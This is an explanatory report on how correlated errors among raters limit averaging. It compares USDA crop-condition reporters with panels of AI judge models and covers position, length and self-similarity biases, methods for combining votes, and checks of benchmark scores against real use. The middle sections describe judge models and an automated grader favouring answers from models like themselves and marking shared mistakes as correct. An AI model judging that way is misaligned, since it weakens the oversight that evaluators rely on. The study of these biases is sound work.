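Suppose nine people rate the same cornfield and each is typically wrong by ten points. If their mistakes are unrelated, some ratings will be too high and others too low, and the average will typically be wrong by only 3.3 points. But if all nine look at the field from the same road, where the corn is greener, most of their ratings will be too high and averaging will help much less.

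The correlation between the raters' errors, r, captures this difference. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. If each of n raters has errors with a standard deviation of s, then

variance of the average's error = s² × (r + (1 − r) / n)

The formula comes from adding up the raters' errors. Each rater contributes s² to the variance of the sum, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of raters contributes r × s². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average. Adding raters shrinks the (1 − r) / n term but doesn't change r. The table shows the typical error of the average (the square root of its variance) when s is 10.

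| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.2 | 7.1 |

When r is 0.5, nine raters are only slightly better than three, and no number of raters brings the error below 7.1. Rearranging the same formula gives the equivalent number of independent raters, n / (1 + (n − 1) × r). Nine raters with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 9 / 5, or 1.8, independent raters.

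A constant bias comes on top of this, and adding raters doesn't reduce it.

### Why state figures are steadier than county figures

Many counties have only one or two crop reporters, so there is little to average. Imagine a state with 100 equally large counties, one reporter in each, and a typical error of ten points. The state's figure would be wrong by about one point if the errors were independent, by 2.4 points if r were 0.05 and by 4.6 if it were 0.2. (Real counties differ in acreage, so the large ones count for more and less of the error cancels.)

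Nobody knows the real value of r, but the way reporters work suggests where shared errors could come from. *Does Complexity Pay?* (Li, Irwin and Hubbs, 2023) lists the reporters' sources as what they see in the fields, conversations with farmers and local knowledge. While a badly chosen route affects one county, a rumour of crop disease can reach every farmer in the region and, through them, many reporters.

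Some counties may also share a reporter, in which case their errors are identical. In Rosales's example of corn progress figures for eight counties, four have the same figure at every stage of growth. One reporter covering all four would produce that pattern, and those four counties would then reduce the error of an average no more than one county would.

Rounding usually adds little error to a large average. A reporter who rounds to the nearest ten is typically off by 2.9 points, but across 100 counties in varied condition these errors would mostly cancel, leaving the average off by about 0.3 points. They don't cancel for a grade that is rare everywhere. If 3% of the corn in every county is very poor, reporters who round to the nearest ten will all report 0%, and their average will also be 0%.

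*On the quality of USDA gridded crop condition layers* (Bundy, Gensini and colleagues, 2025) compared county ratings with county yields from 2015 to 2023. By the end of the season, the ratings explained 45% of the variation in corn yields in the average county, compared with about 75% nationally in the same team's study of ten crops. Noise in the county reports probably accounts for part of the gap. Noise in the county yields could also contribute, as could the different years the two studies cover.

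The county ratings in that comparison came from a map on which NASS had blended each area with its surroundings. NASS releases only this map, to protect farmers' privacy, so the raw reports may be noisier. The comparison also covered only nine seasons. With so few, a rating with no connection to yield would explain 12.5% of the variation on average by chance, so the 15% that Bundy and colleagues found for cotton is weak evidence of a connection.

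### How checking reports can tie their errors together

NASS's comparisons with the previous week and with neighbouring counties are most useful where there are few reports. If somebody types 8% instead of 80%, the average of ten equal counties falls by about seven points, but the average of 100 counties falls by less than one.

The same comparisons can make errors more alike. Suppose two neighbouring counties have independent errors, typically of ten points, and a reviewer moves each figure a quarter of the way towards the other. Each county's typical error falls to 7.9 points, and the two figures agree better. But the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.6, so the typical error of their average is still 7.1 points. An analyst who assumed the errors were independent would expect the average to have a typical error of 5.6 points.

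NASS staff follow up on reports that look wrong instead of applying a fixed rule like this one, and a reporter can stand by an unusual figure. But a reporter who expects a follow-up call may choose a less unusual figure, especially when hail really has hit one county and missed its neighbours.

Comparing ratings with the previous week's could similarly spread a sudden change over several reports. If a crop falls from 70% good or excellent to 50%, and the published figure closes half the remaining gap each week, readers will see 60%, then 55%, then 52.5%. NASS could measure both effects by comparing the reports it receives with the figures it publishes.

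Economists have studied a related problem in USDA's monthly production forecasts, which are separate from the condition ratings and rely on yield surveys. When USDA raises one of these forecasts, it tends to raise it again the next month. Earlier research, such as *Do Big Crops Get Bigger and Small Crops Get Smaller?*, treated this as smoothing, in which forecasters keep their revisions small, perhaps to avoid upsetting the markets.

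Goyal and Adjemian (2021), in *Information Rigidities in USDA Forecasts*, tested that explanation on corn, soybean and wheat forecasts from 1985 to 2018 and found no significant evidence for it. They think new information reaches the forecasters late or is too noisy to act on at once. In their model, each forecast is a weighted average of the previous forecast and the one that full information would justify. The previous forecast gets 20% to 50% of the weight for production and 5% to 45% for yield, depending on the month. If that weight is 30% and the justified yield forecast drops from 180 to 170 bushels per acre, the published forecast drops only to 173, and another cut is likely to follow.

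Forecasters who smooth their forecasts could stop doing so, but those who lack information need better data, such as more precise satellite measurements. Adding members to the Agricultural Statistics Board would do little to fix a lack of information, because its members base their estimates on the same surveys.

### Professionals who grade AI

OpenAI's GDPval test shows how much skilled graders can differ. Each model did each of 220 tasks three times, and three experts compared each result with a professional's work, for nine comparisons per task. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

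A single expert's verdict is quite noisy. Patwardhan and colleagues count opposite verdicts as no agreement and a tie paired with a win or a loss as half agreement. By this measure, two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, while the experts agreed 71% of the time. When other experts re-rated tasks GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings.

Averaging should reduce the errors that experts make independently. Leaving ties aside, if experts are equally accurate and err independently, 71% agreement between them means that each is right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. But if experts tend to be swayed by the same things, such as polished formatting, they will agree on some wrong verdicts, and the 92% is too optimistic. We can't tell from the agreement rate whether their errors are independent.

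Agreement was highest for the least capable models. As with the Remote Labor Index, graders who reject nearly everything will often agree by chance, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that weak models' work is also easier to distinguish from a professional's.

Adding graders doesn't remove errors that come from the task. Nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks give 1,980 verdicts. If these were independent, a win rate of 50% would have a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But all nine comparisons on a task involve the same professional's work, and if that work is unusually weak, the AI model will tend to win all nine. If the nine verdicts always matched, the standard error would be 3.4 points, the same as for 220 single verdicts. The real figure is somewhere in between, and adding tasks would reduce it more than adding graders.

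OpenAI's automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, is based on GPT-5. It agreed with them less on work by capable OpenAI models, which could mean that it is biased towards models from its own family. The grader has no internet access and can run code only in Python, so Patwardhan and colleagues left out 12 tasks that it couldn't grade reliably. Averaging repeated runs of the grader would not fix limitations like these.

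A later project, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), had three judge models from different companies grade GDPval work. They agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%, so this isn't evidence that judge models have caught up with experts. It also isn't clear whether the three models agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes.

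### Position, length and a judge's own work

Judge models often favour an answer because of where it appears. In *Reliability without Validity*, 21 judges compared pairs of answers in both orders, so a judge with no position preference would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from half, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 and Qwen 3 8B was 19.2. Repeating the question doesn't remove this bias, because Qwen 3 8B was also among the most consistent judges, giving nearly the same verdicts every time, including those that depended on position.

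Using several judges may not help either. *BayesJudge* (2026) presented pairs of summaries in both orders and counted how often a judge chose the same position each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position once. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models come from three companies, but all lean towards the second position, so an average of their verdicts would too.

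If judges give a fixed bonus to whichever answer they see second, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the bonus, because each answer receives it once. This needs no additional judges.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found a reason why judges might share a bias. They had four judge models compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary when the article came last and the first summary when the article came first. Using one layout for every judge on a panel may therefore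 give them all the same bias.

Letting the judges call a pair equal and adding a reflection step when judging each criterion together cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Many of the reversals probably happened because the summaries were about equally good and the judge had to pick one.

A small average position bias can still change individual results. Xu and colleagues compared rankings made with a fixed rubric order and with a balanced order. Even for the judge with the smallest overall position bias, the top-ranked answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases.

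The evidence on length is mixed. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. After they made every summary about a tenth as long as its article, the slightly longer one won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the important facts. By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). Its answers probably differed more in quality, which would make length less likely to decide the result.

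Changing the judge may not remove a preference for longer answers, because other judges may share it. Controlling the length of the answers, as Zarei and colleagues did, removes this preference, but it also removes any real advantage of a fuller answer.

Zarei and colleagues tested one model, GPT-OSS-120b, as both writer and judge of summaries, and found no overall preference for its own work. But judges can favour work by models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) showed this with nine judges and 39 other models. The judges judged whether answers to difficult questions were right, without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model got only 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the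 questions and the Llama model got 51%.

Goel and colleagues measured similarity by comparing how often two models gave the same answer with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

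This can happen without favouritism, because a judge that rates a wrong answer as correct will do so whichever model gives it, and models similar to the judge give that answer more often. Leaving models from the judge's own company out of the ranking doesn't solve the problem, because models from other companies may share the judge's mistakes.

### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

Models from different companies share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

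Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did accurate models, even from different companies. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because both people and models tend to pick some wrong answers more often than others.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underestimated stronger models because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

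Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine judge models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes

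With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Choosing models from different families hardly helped, since the correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on the same tasks. That comparison somewhat favors people, because their own majority defined the right answer and so could never be wrong.

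More accurate judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Each model picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with the roughly 98% expected if their errors had been independent.

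Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of that correlation. Suppose 3% of the key is wrong, and each judge independently makes a real mistake on 5% of the questions. The judges would appear about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.33, because they are usually all marked wrong on the questions where the key is wrong. This wouldn't fully account for the correlation of 0.56, and the key's real error rate may be below 3%.

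Shared errors also make a comparison of two AI systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, vote on sets of 100 pairs. In one category, the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the sets when every vote was treated as separate evidence, but in only 52% when each pair was treated as one observation. Evaluators who want a trustworthy margin of error should therefore base it on the number of pairs rather than the number of votes.

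### More raters, different raters or outcomes?

More raters are worth paying for as long as most of the error is individual. The individual and shared parts of the formula are equal when n = (1 − r) / r. If r is 0.05, they are equal at 19 raters, so a second or third reporter would improve a county's figure a lot. Adding raters also reduces the effect of experts' individual slips and one-off typing errors. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the shared part is already larger with two judges, and a tenth judge would add almost nothing.

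Errors that only some raters make can be reduced by adding different raters or by having the same raters work under different conditions. If all the crop reporters drive the main roads, the group needs someone who sees the back fields. An AI judge that favors the second answer it is shown should also be given the answers in the opposite order. New raters must make different mistakes from the existing ones, and models from different companies may still make the same mistakes.

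Raters also have to be accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones. The two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07, and the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5% but stayed below the 93.3% of the three best models alone. On a set of safety questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% compared with 67.3% for the six leading models. Whether weaker raters help therefore depends on the task and on how much weight they get.

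Sometimes every available rater makes the same error, and only the outcome can reveal it. In early June 2012, adding reporters would not have revealed the coming drought. If all the judge models have learned the same false claim, they will all accept an answer that contains it, and their agreement will look like good evidence.

Measuring r also requires outcomes, because an evaluator can't tell a shared error from a shared success without knowing the right answer. Kohli's estimate of the panel's worth stabilized after about 200 items, so even a small set of known answers can show whether another judge is worth adding.

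## How should many ratings be combined into one score?

Combining ratings into one score requires deciding how much each rating counts. Crop forecasters have used methods ranging from adding two percentages together to fitting a statistical model with terms for every state and week. They can check each method against decades of harvests to see whether the more complex ones forecast better.

### From five grades to a yield forecast

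The simplest method is to fit a straight line that predicts the yield from the good-to-excellent share and the year.

Bain and Fortenbery use all five grades, with weights that rise in equal steps:

index = 1 × excellent + 0.75 × good + 0.5 × fair + 0.25 × poor + 0 × very poor

The corn rating of 1 August 2016 (20% excellent, 56% good, 18% fair, 5% poor and 1% very poor) gives a score of 72.25 out of 100. This is equivalent to a condition index of 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 5, since (3.89 − 1) / 4 = 0.7225. The two versions lead to identical forecasts.

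Forecasters can also estimate the weights from past harvests. Kruse and Smith did this in *Yield Estimation Throughout the Growing Season* after the 1993 floods, when officials had only imprecise information about crop damage. They estimated a separate set of weights for each week of the season and required that a better grade never get a lower weight than a worse one.

*Forecasting Crop Yields with Condition Indices* (Fackler and Norwood, 1999) interprets each weight as the average yield of the acres in that grade. On this view, an acre rated excellent counts the same in June as in September, so the paper uses one set of weights all season. Weights that change during the season have an advantage early on, because a crop rated excellent in June can still be damaged over the summer.

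Abandoned fields complicate the estimates because official yields and the ratings both leave them out. In an example from Fackler and Norwood, the average yield rises from 35 to 40 bushels per acre when farmers abandon the worst two-fifths of the crop instead of the worst fifth. Fackler and Norwood therefore assumed that farmers harvest none of the very poor acres, and left them out.

| Grade | Equal-step weight | Estimated corn yield, as a multiple of trend yield |
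|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Good | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Excellent | 1.00 | 1.29 |

By these estimates, moving an acre from fair to good adds more than twice as much corn as moving it from poor to fair.

For 1 August 2016, the estimated weights give

(5 × 0.603 + 18 × 0.750 + 56 × 1.086 + 20 × 1.294) / 99 = 1.043

The divisor is 99 because the calculation leaves out the 1% rated very poor. Kub's figures imply a 2016 trend yield of about 167.6 bushels per acre, which gives a forecast of 174.8. The actual yield was 174.6. Some of that accuracy is luck, and nobody could have used this trend line in 2016 because Kub published her figures in 2021.

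Weights estimated from only a few harvests can be badly wrong. Fackler and Norwood had 251 weekly corn reports but only 13 harvests, because all the reports in a season share the same final yield. An ordinary regression gave fair cotton a weight of 1.13 and good cotton 0.96, so the forecast would have fallen when cotton improved from fair to good. The weights became sensible only after Fackler and Norwood allowed for the overlap between one week's forecast error and the next.

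Even then, their corn forecasts at the start of October had a typical error of 6.1 bushels, compared with 4.2 for USDA's own forecasts. Their error was larger despite the advantage of having fitted the weights to the same harvests they were forecasting.

The most elaborate method is Beguería and Maneta's ordinal model, which estimates how far apart the grades are and removes lasting differences between states, years and weeks. A second equation uses the adjusted ratings to forecast each state's yield, allowing each state its own trend and response to the ratings. By the end of the season, the forecasts typically explained over 90% of the variation in yields (75% for cotton). Those yields still included the long-run trend, which is easy to predict, so this figure isn't comparable with the 85% that Irwin and Good found after removing the trend.

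### Five methods on the same harvests

Beguería and Maneta reported that their model was more accurate than simpler ones. In the 2025 version of *Does Complexity Pay?*, Li and colleagues tested this claim by comparing the model with four simpler methods on the same corn and soybean harvests. Three of the four use the good-to-excellent share: one nationally, one state by state, and one nationally with a correction for high early ratings. The fourth uses equal-step weights. The comparison did not include weights estimated from yields.

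Every forecast used only information available at the time. For example, to forecast the 2000 harvest in early June, the national method fitted its line to the final ratings and yields from 1986 to 1999, then applied it to that week's rating. The corrected version first adjusted the rating by the average gap between the same week's rating and the final rating in each of the previous ten years. Li and colleagues repeated this for every week of the season in each year to 2022.

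They measured accuracy by the root mean squared percentage error:

typical error = √(average of (100 × (actual yield − forecast) / actual yield)²)

The table gives the results for selected weeks, from the 2023 draft of the study.

| Method | Corn, early June | Corn, mid-July | Corn, late September | Soybeans, mid-June | Soybeans, mid-July | Soybeans, late September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
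| Ordinal model | 7.6% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 6.8% | 3.6% |
| Good-to-excellent share, national | 8.8% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.0% | 3.8% |
| The same, corrected for high early ratings | 7.6% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Good-to-excellent share, by state | 8.3% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 8.0% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Equal-step weights | 8.5% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

Across all weeks and methods, the errors ranged from 3.4% to 8.8% for corn and from 3.6% to 8.0% for soybeans. For a corn yield of 180 bushels per acre, that is an error of about 6 to 16 bushels.

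For corn, all five methods clearly beat a forecast based on the trend alone after the first few weeks, and the ordinal model and the corrected share beat it in every week. For soybeans, no method consistently beat the trend until early August. The choice of method mattered much less than the date of the forecast. Every method's corn error fell by at least three percentage points between early June and mid-July, and in mid-July the best and worst methods differed by only 0.4 points.

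Li and colleagues then compared the ordinal model with each rival in each week, testing whether the average difference in squared errors could be due to chance. The ordinal model had no significant advantage in any of the 128 comparisons (68 for corn and 60 for soybeans). The draft lists one result just under the 5% threshold, which favours the corrected share for soybeans in late July. Chance alone would produce about six results below that threshold in 128 independent tests. A test combining all the weeks of a season also found no significant advantage for the ordinal model.

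They also tried the plain average of the five forecasts. It ranked first for corn in every week but one, and for soybeans until mid-August, after which the state-by-state share ranked first. In the draft, the average stays ahead for soybeans in the later weeks too. The average's lead was never statistically significant.

The five methods make similar errors, which limits how much averaging can reduce the error. If each has a typical error of 5% and the correlation between their errors is 0.9, the formula from the previous section gives their average an error of 4.8%. But averaging protects against choosing the wrong method. The best single method changed from week to week, and the squared error of an average forecast can never exceed the average of the individual squared errors.

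### Why the earlier study found otherwise

Beguería and Maneta tested their model by leaving out one year at a time. To forecast 2005, for example, they fitted the yield equation to all the other years, including those after 2005. A real forecaster in 2005 would not have known how fast yields would rise. The ordinal model that produced the index had also already used the ratings from the year being forecast, because they left that year out only when fitting the yield equation.

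The accuracy figures for the rival methods came from their original publications, which covered different periods. Kruse and Smith's figures, for instance, covered 1986 to 1993, a period that included the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993. A method could therefore look worse simply because its test years were harder.

Beguería and Maneta tested their ordinal model on years left out when building it. They point out that this usually gives a worse result than measuring how well a model fits the years used to build it. The comparison was therefore unreliable, but it did not favour their model in every respect.

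The later study also has a weakness, because it covers just over 20 harvests. Suppose the ordinal model's true typical error was 4.5% and a rival's was 5%, with a correlation of 0.9 between their errors. With 22 harvests and bell-shaped errors, a test like this would detect the difference only about one time in six. Detecting it four times in five would take about 150 harvests.

Testing every week adds little evidence, because forecasts from the same season tend to err in the same direction. In the draft, an error of one percentage point in the ordinal model's early June corn forecast went with an error of about 0.7 points in the same direction on 1 July. The results therefore can't show that the methods are equally good, but any advantage of the ordinal model was too small or too inconsistent to detect over two decades, which is a good reason to start with a simpler method.

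### Scores from pairwise votes

A plain average is harder to use when the ratings are votes between pairs of AI systems, because each system may have faced different opponents. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, handles this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's strength − B's strength))

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose four systems, A, B, C and D, have played three matches of 100 votes each. A beat B by 60 to 40, A beat D by 90 to 10, and C beat D by 70 to 30.

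| System | Share of its votes won | Estimated odds of beating D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 9 to 1 |
| B | 40% | 6 to 1 |
| C | 70% | 2.3 to 1 |
| D | 20% | – |

B never met D, but the model estimates the odds between them from their results against A. A's odds are 9 to 1 against D and 1.5 to 1 against B, so B's odds against D are 9 / 1.5, or 6 to 1. By the same reasoning, B would beat C about 72% of the time. C won a much larger share of its votes than B did because C faced only the weakest system, D, while B faced only the strongest, A.

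If every pair of systems had been compared equally often, the plain win rate would have put them in the same order as the model. Arena needs the model because new systems keep arriving and the number of votes varies from one pair to another. Using the model requires an extra assumption, that a single number describes each system's strength. If C is good at exactly the tasks B does badly, the prediction of 72% will be wrong.

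Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, so that they look like chess ratings. It also gives each system a rank spread, which is the best and worst rank it could hold, given the uncertainty in all the scores. The site's ranking code, published under the name LMArena, includes an adjustment for systems with few votes and an extended model that can account for the style of an answer, such as its length.

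The extended model can also remove biases in how people vote. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began an experiment in March 2026 that turned 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. When it examined these votes, it found that people favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias:

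log odds that left beats right = left's strength − right's strength + left-side bonus + same-company bonus

The same-company bonus is positive if it helps the left-hand model and negative if it helps the right-hand one. Suppose two equally good models meet 1,000 times, neither has the same-company advantage, and the left-hand one wins 550. The left-side bonus is then the natural logarithm of 550 / 450, or 0.20, so winning 55% of votes from the left against an equal opponent does not raise a model's score.

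Placing each model on the left half the time would also balance out the left-side bonus, but it wouldn't remove the same-company advantage. That advantage would help popular companies most, because more conversations start with one of their models. Adding a term for the same-company advantage removes it, but somebody has to notice the bias first.

Changing the weights can't fix a score that counts the wrong cases. Arena's leaderboard for AI agents has a measure called steerability, which until September 2026 recorded only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. Suppose users correct one model twice in 100 turns and it fixes one of the two mistakes, while they correct a second model 20 times in 100 turns and it fixes 15. The first model would have scored 50% and the second 75%, although the first made far fewer mistakes. Arena now scores every turn it can judge, so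 a model gets credit for being right the first time.

### Weighting by acreage or by whoever votes

USDA weights each state by its planted acres, so a state doesn't gain influence by having more reporters. Li and colleagues also weighted states by acreage when they combined state forecasts, but they used harvested acres averaged over the previous five years, which suits a forecast of bushels per harvested acre.

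Arena's main score has no equivalent of acreage. The voters and their questions largely determine what it measures. When Arena started counting votes from converted chats in May 2026, it noted that these chats contained more coding and longer, harder questions. A change like this can move a model's score even if the model stays the same. For example, if a model wins 70% of its votes on coding and 50% on everything else, its overall win rate rises from 54% to 58% when coding goes from 20% to 40% of the votes.

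To prevent this, an evaluator can fix the weight of each kind of task in advance:

overall win rate = sum of (weight of each kind of task × win rate on that kind)

With coding fixed at 20% of the weight, the win rate stays at 54% however many programmers take part. The difficulty is choosing the weights. Acres are an obvious measure for corn, but an AI evaluator could count users, hours of work or client spending, and each would give a different answer. A company choosing a model for its own staff has an easier choice, because it can use the mix of tasks they do.

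Fixed weights can also make a score noisier. Suppose 9,900 votes concern everyday questions and 100 concern legal ones. If all 10,000 votes count equally, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If each subject gets half the weight, the standard error is 2.5 points, because half the score depends on the 100 legal votes. NASS has the same problem when a large county has a single reporter. The remedy in both cases is to collect more ratings for heavily weighted groups that have few.

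Reweighting also can't correct for people who never vote. If lawyers avoid the site, giving legal questions more weight only gives more influence to the non-lawyers who asked them. The choice of which scores to publish matters too, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* found in its study of private testing on Arena. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promises open ranking code and a fraction of the votes, so outsiders can try other weights on that sample.

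### Weighting raters by their reliability

Neither USDA's formula nor a basic Bradley–Terry score gives more weight to a rater with a better record. The Dawid–Skene method, which two statisticians proposed in 1979, does so even when nobody knows the right answers. It estimates how often each rater gives each verdict on good work and on bad work, then combines the verdicts:

odds that the work is good = prior odds × product over raters of (chance of the rater's verdict if the work is good / chance of that verdict if it is bad)

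Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time, judges B and C are each right 60% of the time, and half of all work is good. A calls an answer good, while B and C call it bad. The odds that it is good are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1

The answer is therefore good with a probability of 80%, although the majority rejected it.

To estimate the raters' accuracy, a computer usually starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as correct. It scores each rater against those verdicts, uses the scores to improve the verdicts, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. A rater who often agrees with other reliable raters gets a high weight.

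This works well if the raters make independent mistakes, but judge models often make the same ones. Suppose four judges always give the same verdict and are right 70% of the time, while a fifth works independently and is right 85% of the time. The four always determine the majority verdict, so the method estimates that they are 100% accurate. The fifth agrees with them 64% of the time (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15), so the method estimates that it is 64% accurate. The combined verdict is right 70% of the time, so the evaluator would do better to use the fifth judge alone.

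### Allowing for easy and difficult questions

Item response models, which come from educational testing, apply similar reasoning to the questions. The common two-parameter version is

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Discrimination measures how sharply a question separates strong systems from weak ones. When discrimination is zero, every system has the same chance of answering correctly, so the question can't help measure ability.

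Suppose one system correctly answers 50% of a set of questions with difficulty 2, and another correctly answers 73% of a set with difficulty 0. If every question has a discrimination of 1, the first system's ability is 2 and the second's is 1. The first would have correctly answered 88% of the easier set. Ranking the systems by percentage correct would put them in the wrong order, because they took different tests.

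If all the systems answer the same questions, using the model makes less difference to the results. If the questions also have equal discrimination, counting right answers ranks the systems in the same order as their estimated abilities. The ranking can change when discrimination varies, because the model then weights each right answer in proportion to its question's discrimination.

Estimating these weights reliably takes results from many systems. Results from only ten systems on 1,000 questions have the same weakness as 251 crop reports from 13 harvests. The estimates can still help find faulty questions. If weak systems answer a question correctly more often than strong ones, the answer key may be wrong.

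### Panels of judge models

A panel can combine its verdicts by majority vote or its scores by averaging. For three judges who are each right with probability p and make independent mistakes,

chance that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6%. As the previous section showed, shared mistakes usually make the real gain much smaller.

Averaging scores uses more information than taking a vote, but it gives extra influence to judges who spread their scores widely.

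| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 | 60 |
| Judge B | 70 | 74 |
| Judge C | 71 | 75 |
| Average | 73.7 | 69.7 |

The first answer has the higher average, although two of the three judges prefer the second. Judge A may have seen a serious fault in the second answer, and the average should reflect that. But if A simply uses more of the scale than the others do, the first answer wins only because of that habit. Rescaling each judge's scores to have the same spread over a large set of answers removes this effect and still lets a judge express a strong preference about one answer.

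A uniformly harsh judge causes no problem if every judge scores every answer, because the harshness lowers all the averages equally. If different judges score different answers, the evaluator has to estimate each judge's severity, for instance with the many-facet Rasch model that exam boards use.

An evaluator could also give better raters more weight, but this helps only if the weights are accurate. Suppose two raters make independent errors, typically 8 points for one and 12 for the other. A plain average has a typical error of 7.2 points, and weights of 70% and 30% reduce it to 6.7. If both raters are equally good, with typical errors of 10 points, the same weights raise the error from 7.1 to 7.6, about as much as they reduced it in the first case.

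Accuracy figures from a small sample can easily produce such a mistake. On 20 test items, a judge who is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so two equally good judges may well score ten points apart. The risk is much smaller with several hundred items. AI evaluators can often collect that many, whereas crop forecasters get only one national harvest a year.

Recent experiments with judge models suggest that the value of weighting depends on the panel and the task. Giving all the weight to the best of Kohli's nine judges would have barely changed accuracy on one set of sentences but clearly improved it on the other. Hossain and colleagues got their best results on one task from their three strongest models, and on another from a panel that included small models.

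## Do ratings of AI systems predict results in use?

Researchers usually check a judge of AI work against an answer key or other people's opinions. A few studies have instead compared the judge's ratings with what happened when somebody used the work, which is the closest AI evaluation comes to checking crop ratings against the harvest.

Scores can rank AI systems correctly and still be too high or too low. Suppose testers give three systems scores of 60, 70 and 80, and a company later finds that it can use 20%, 30% and 40% of their work. The order is right, but each score is 40 points too high. Subtracting 40 fixes the level for these three systems. Then a new system scores 90, and the company can use only 35% of its work. The corrected score is 50, which is too high, and the system ranks first by score but second by usable work. An evaluator therefore has to check the order, the level and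 whether both still hold for new systems. Late in the season, corn ratings do fairly well on all three checks, but AI evaluators have much less evidence to work with.

### Is the level right?

SWE-bench Verified tests AI models on 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a patch (a change to the code) for each problem, and a program runs tests to see whether the patch works. A score of 60% means that the model's patches passed the tests for 300 of the 500 problems, which readers could naturally take to mean that it can solve 60% of such problems.

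METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, checked this with the people who decide what goes into a project's code. Four of these maintainers, from three projects, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released in 2024 and 2025. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted in the past, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. Some of their rejections of AI patches were therefore probably noise too, and METR adjusts for this:

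adjusted acceptance = share of AI patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

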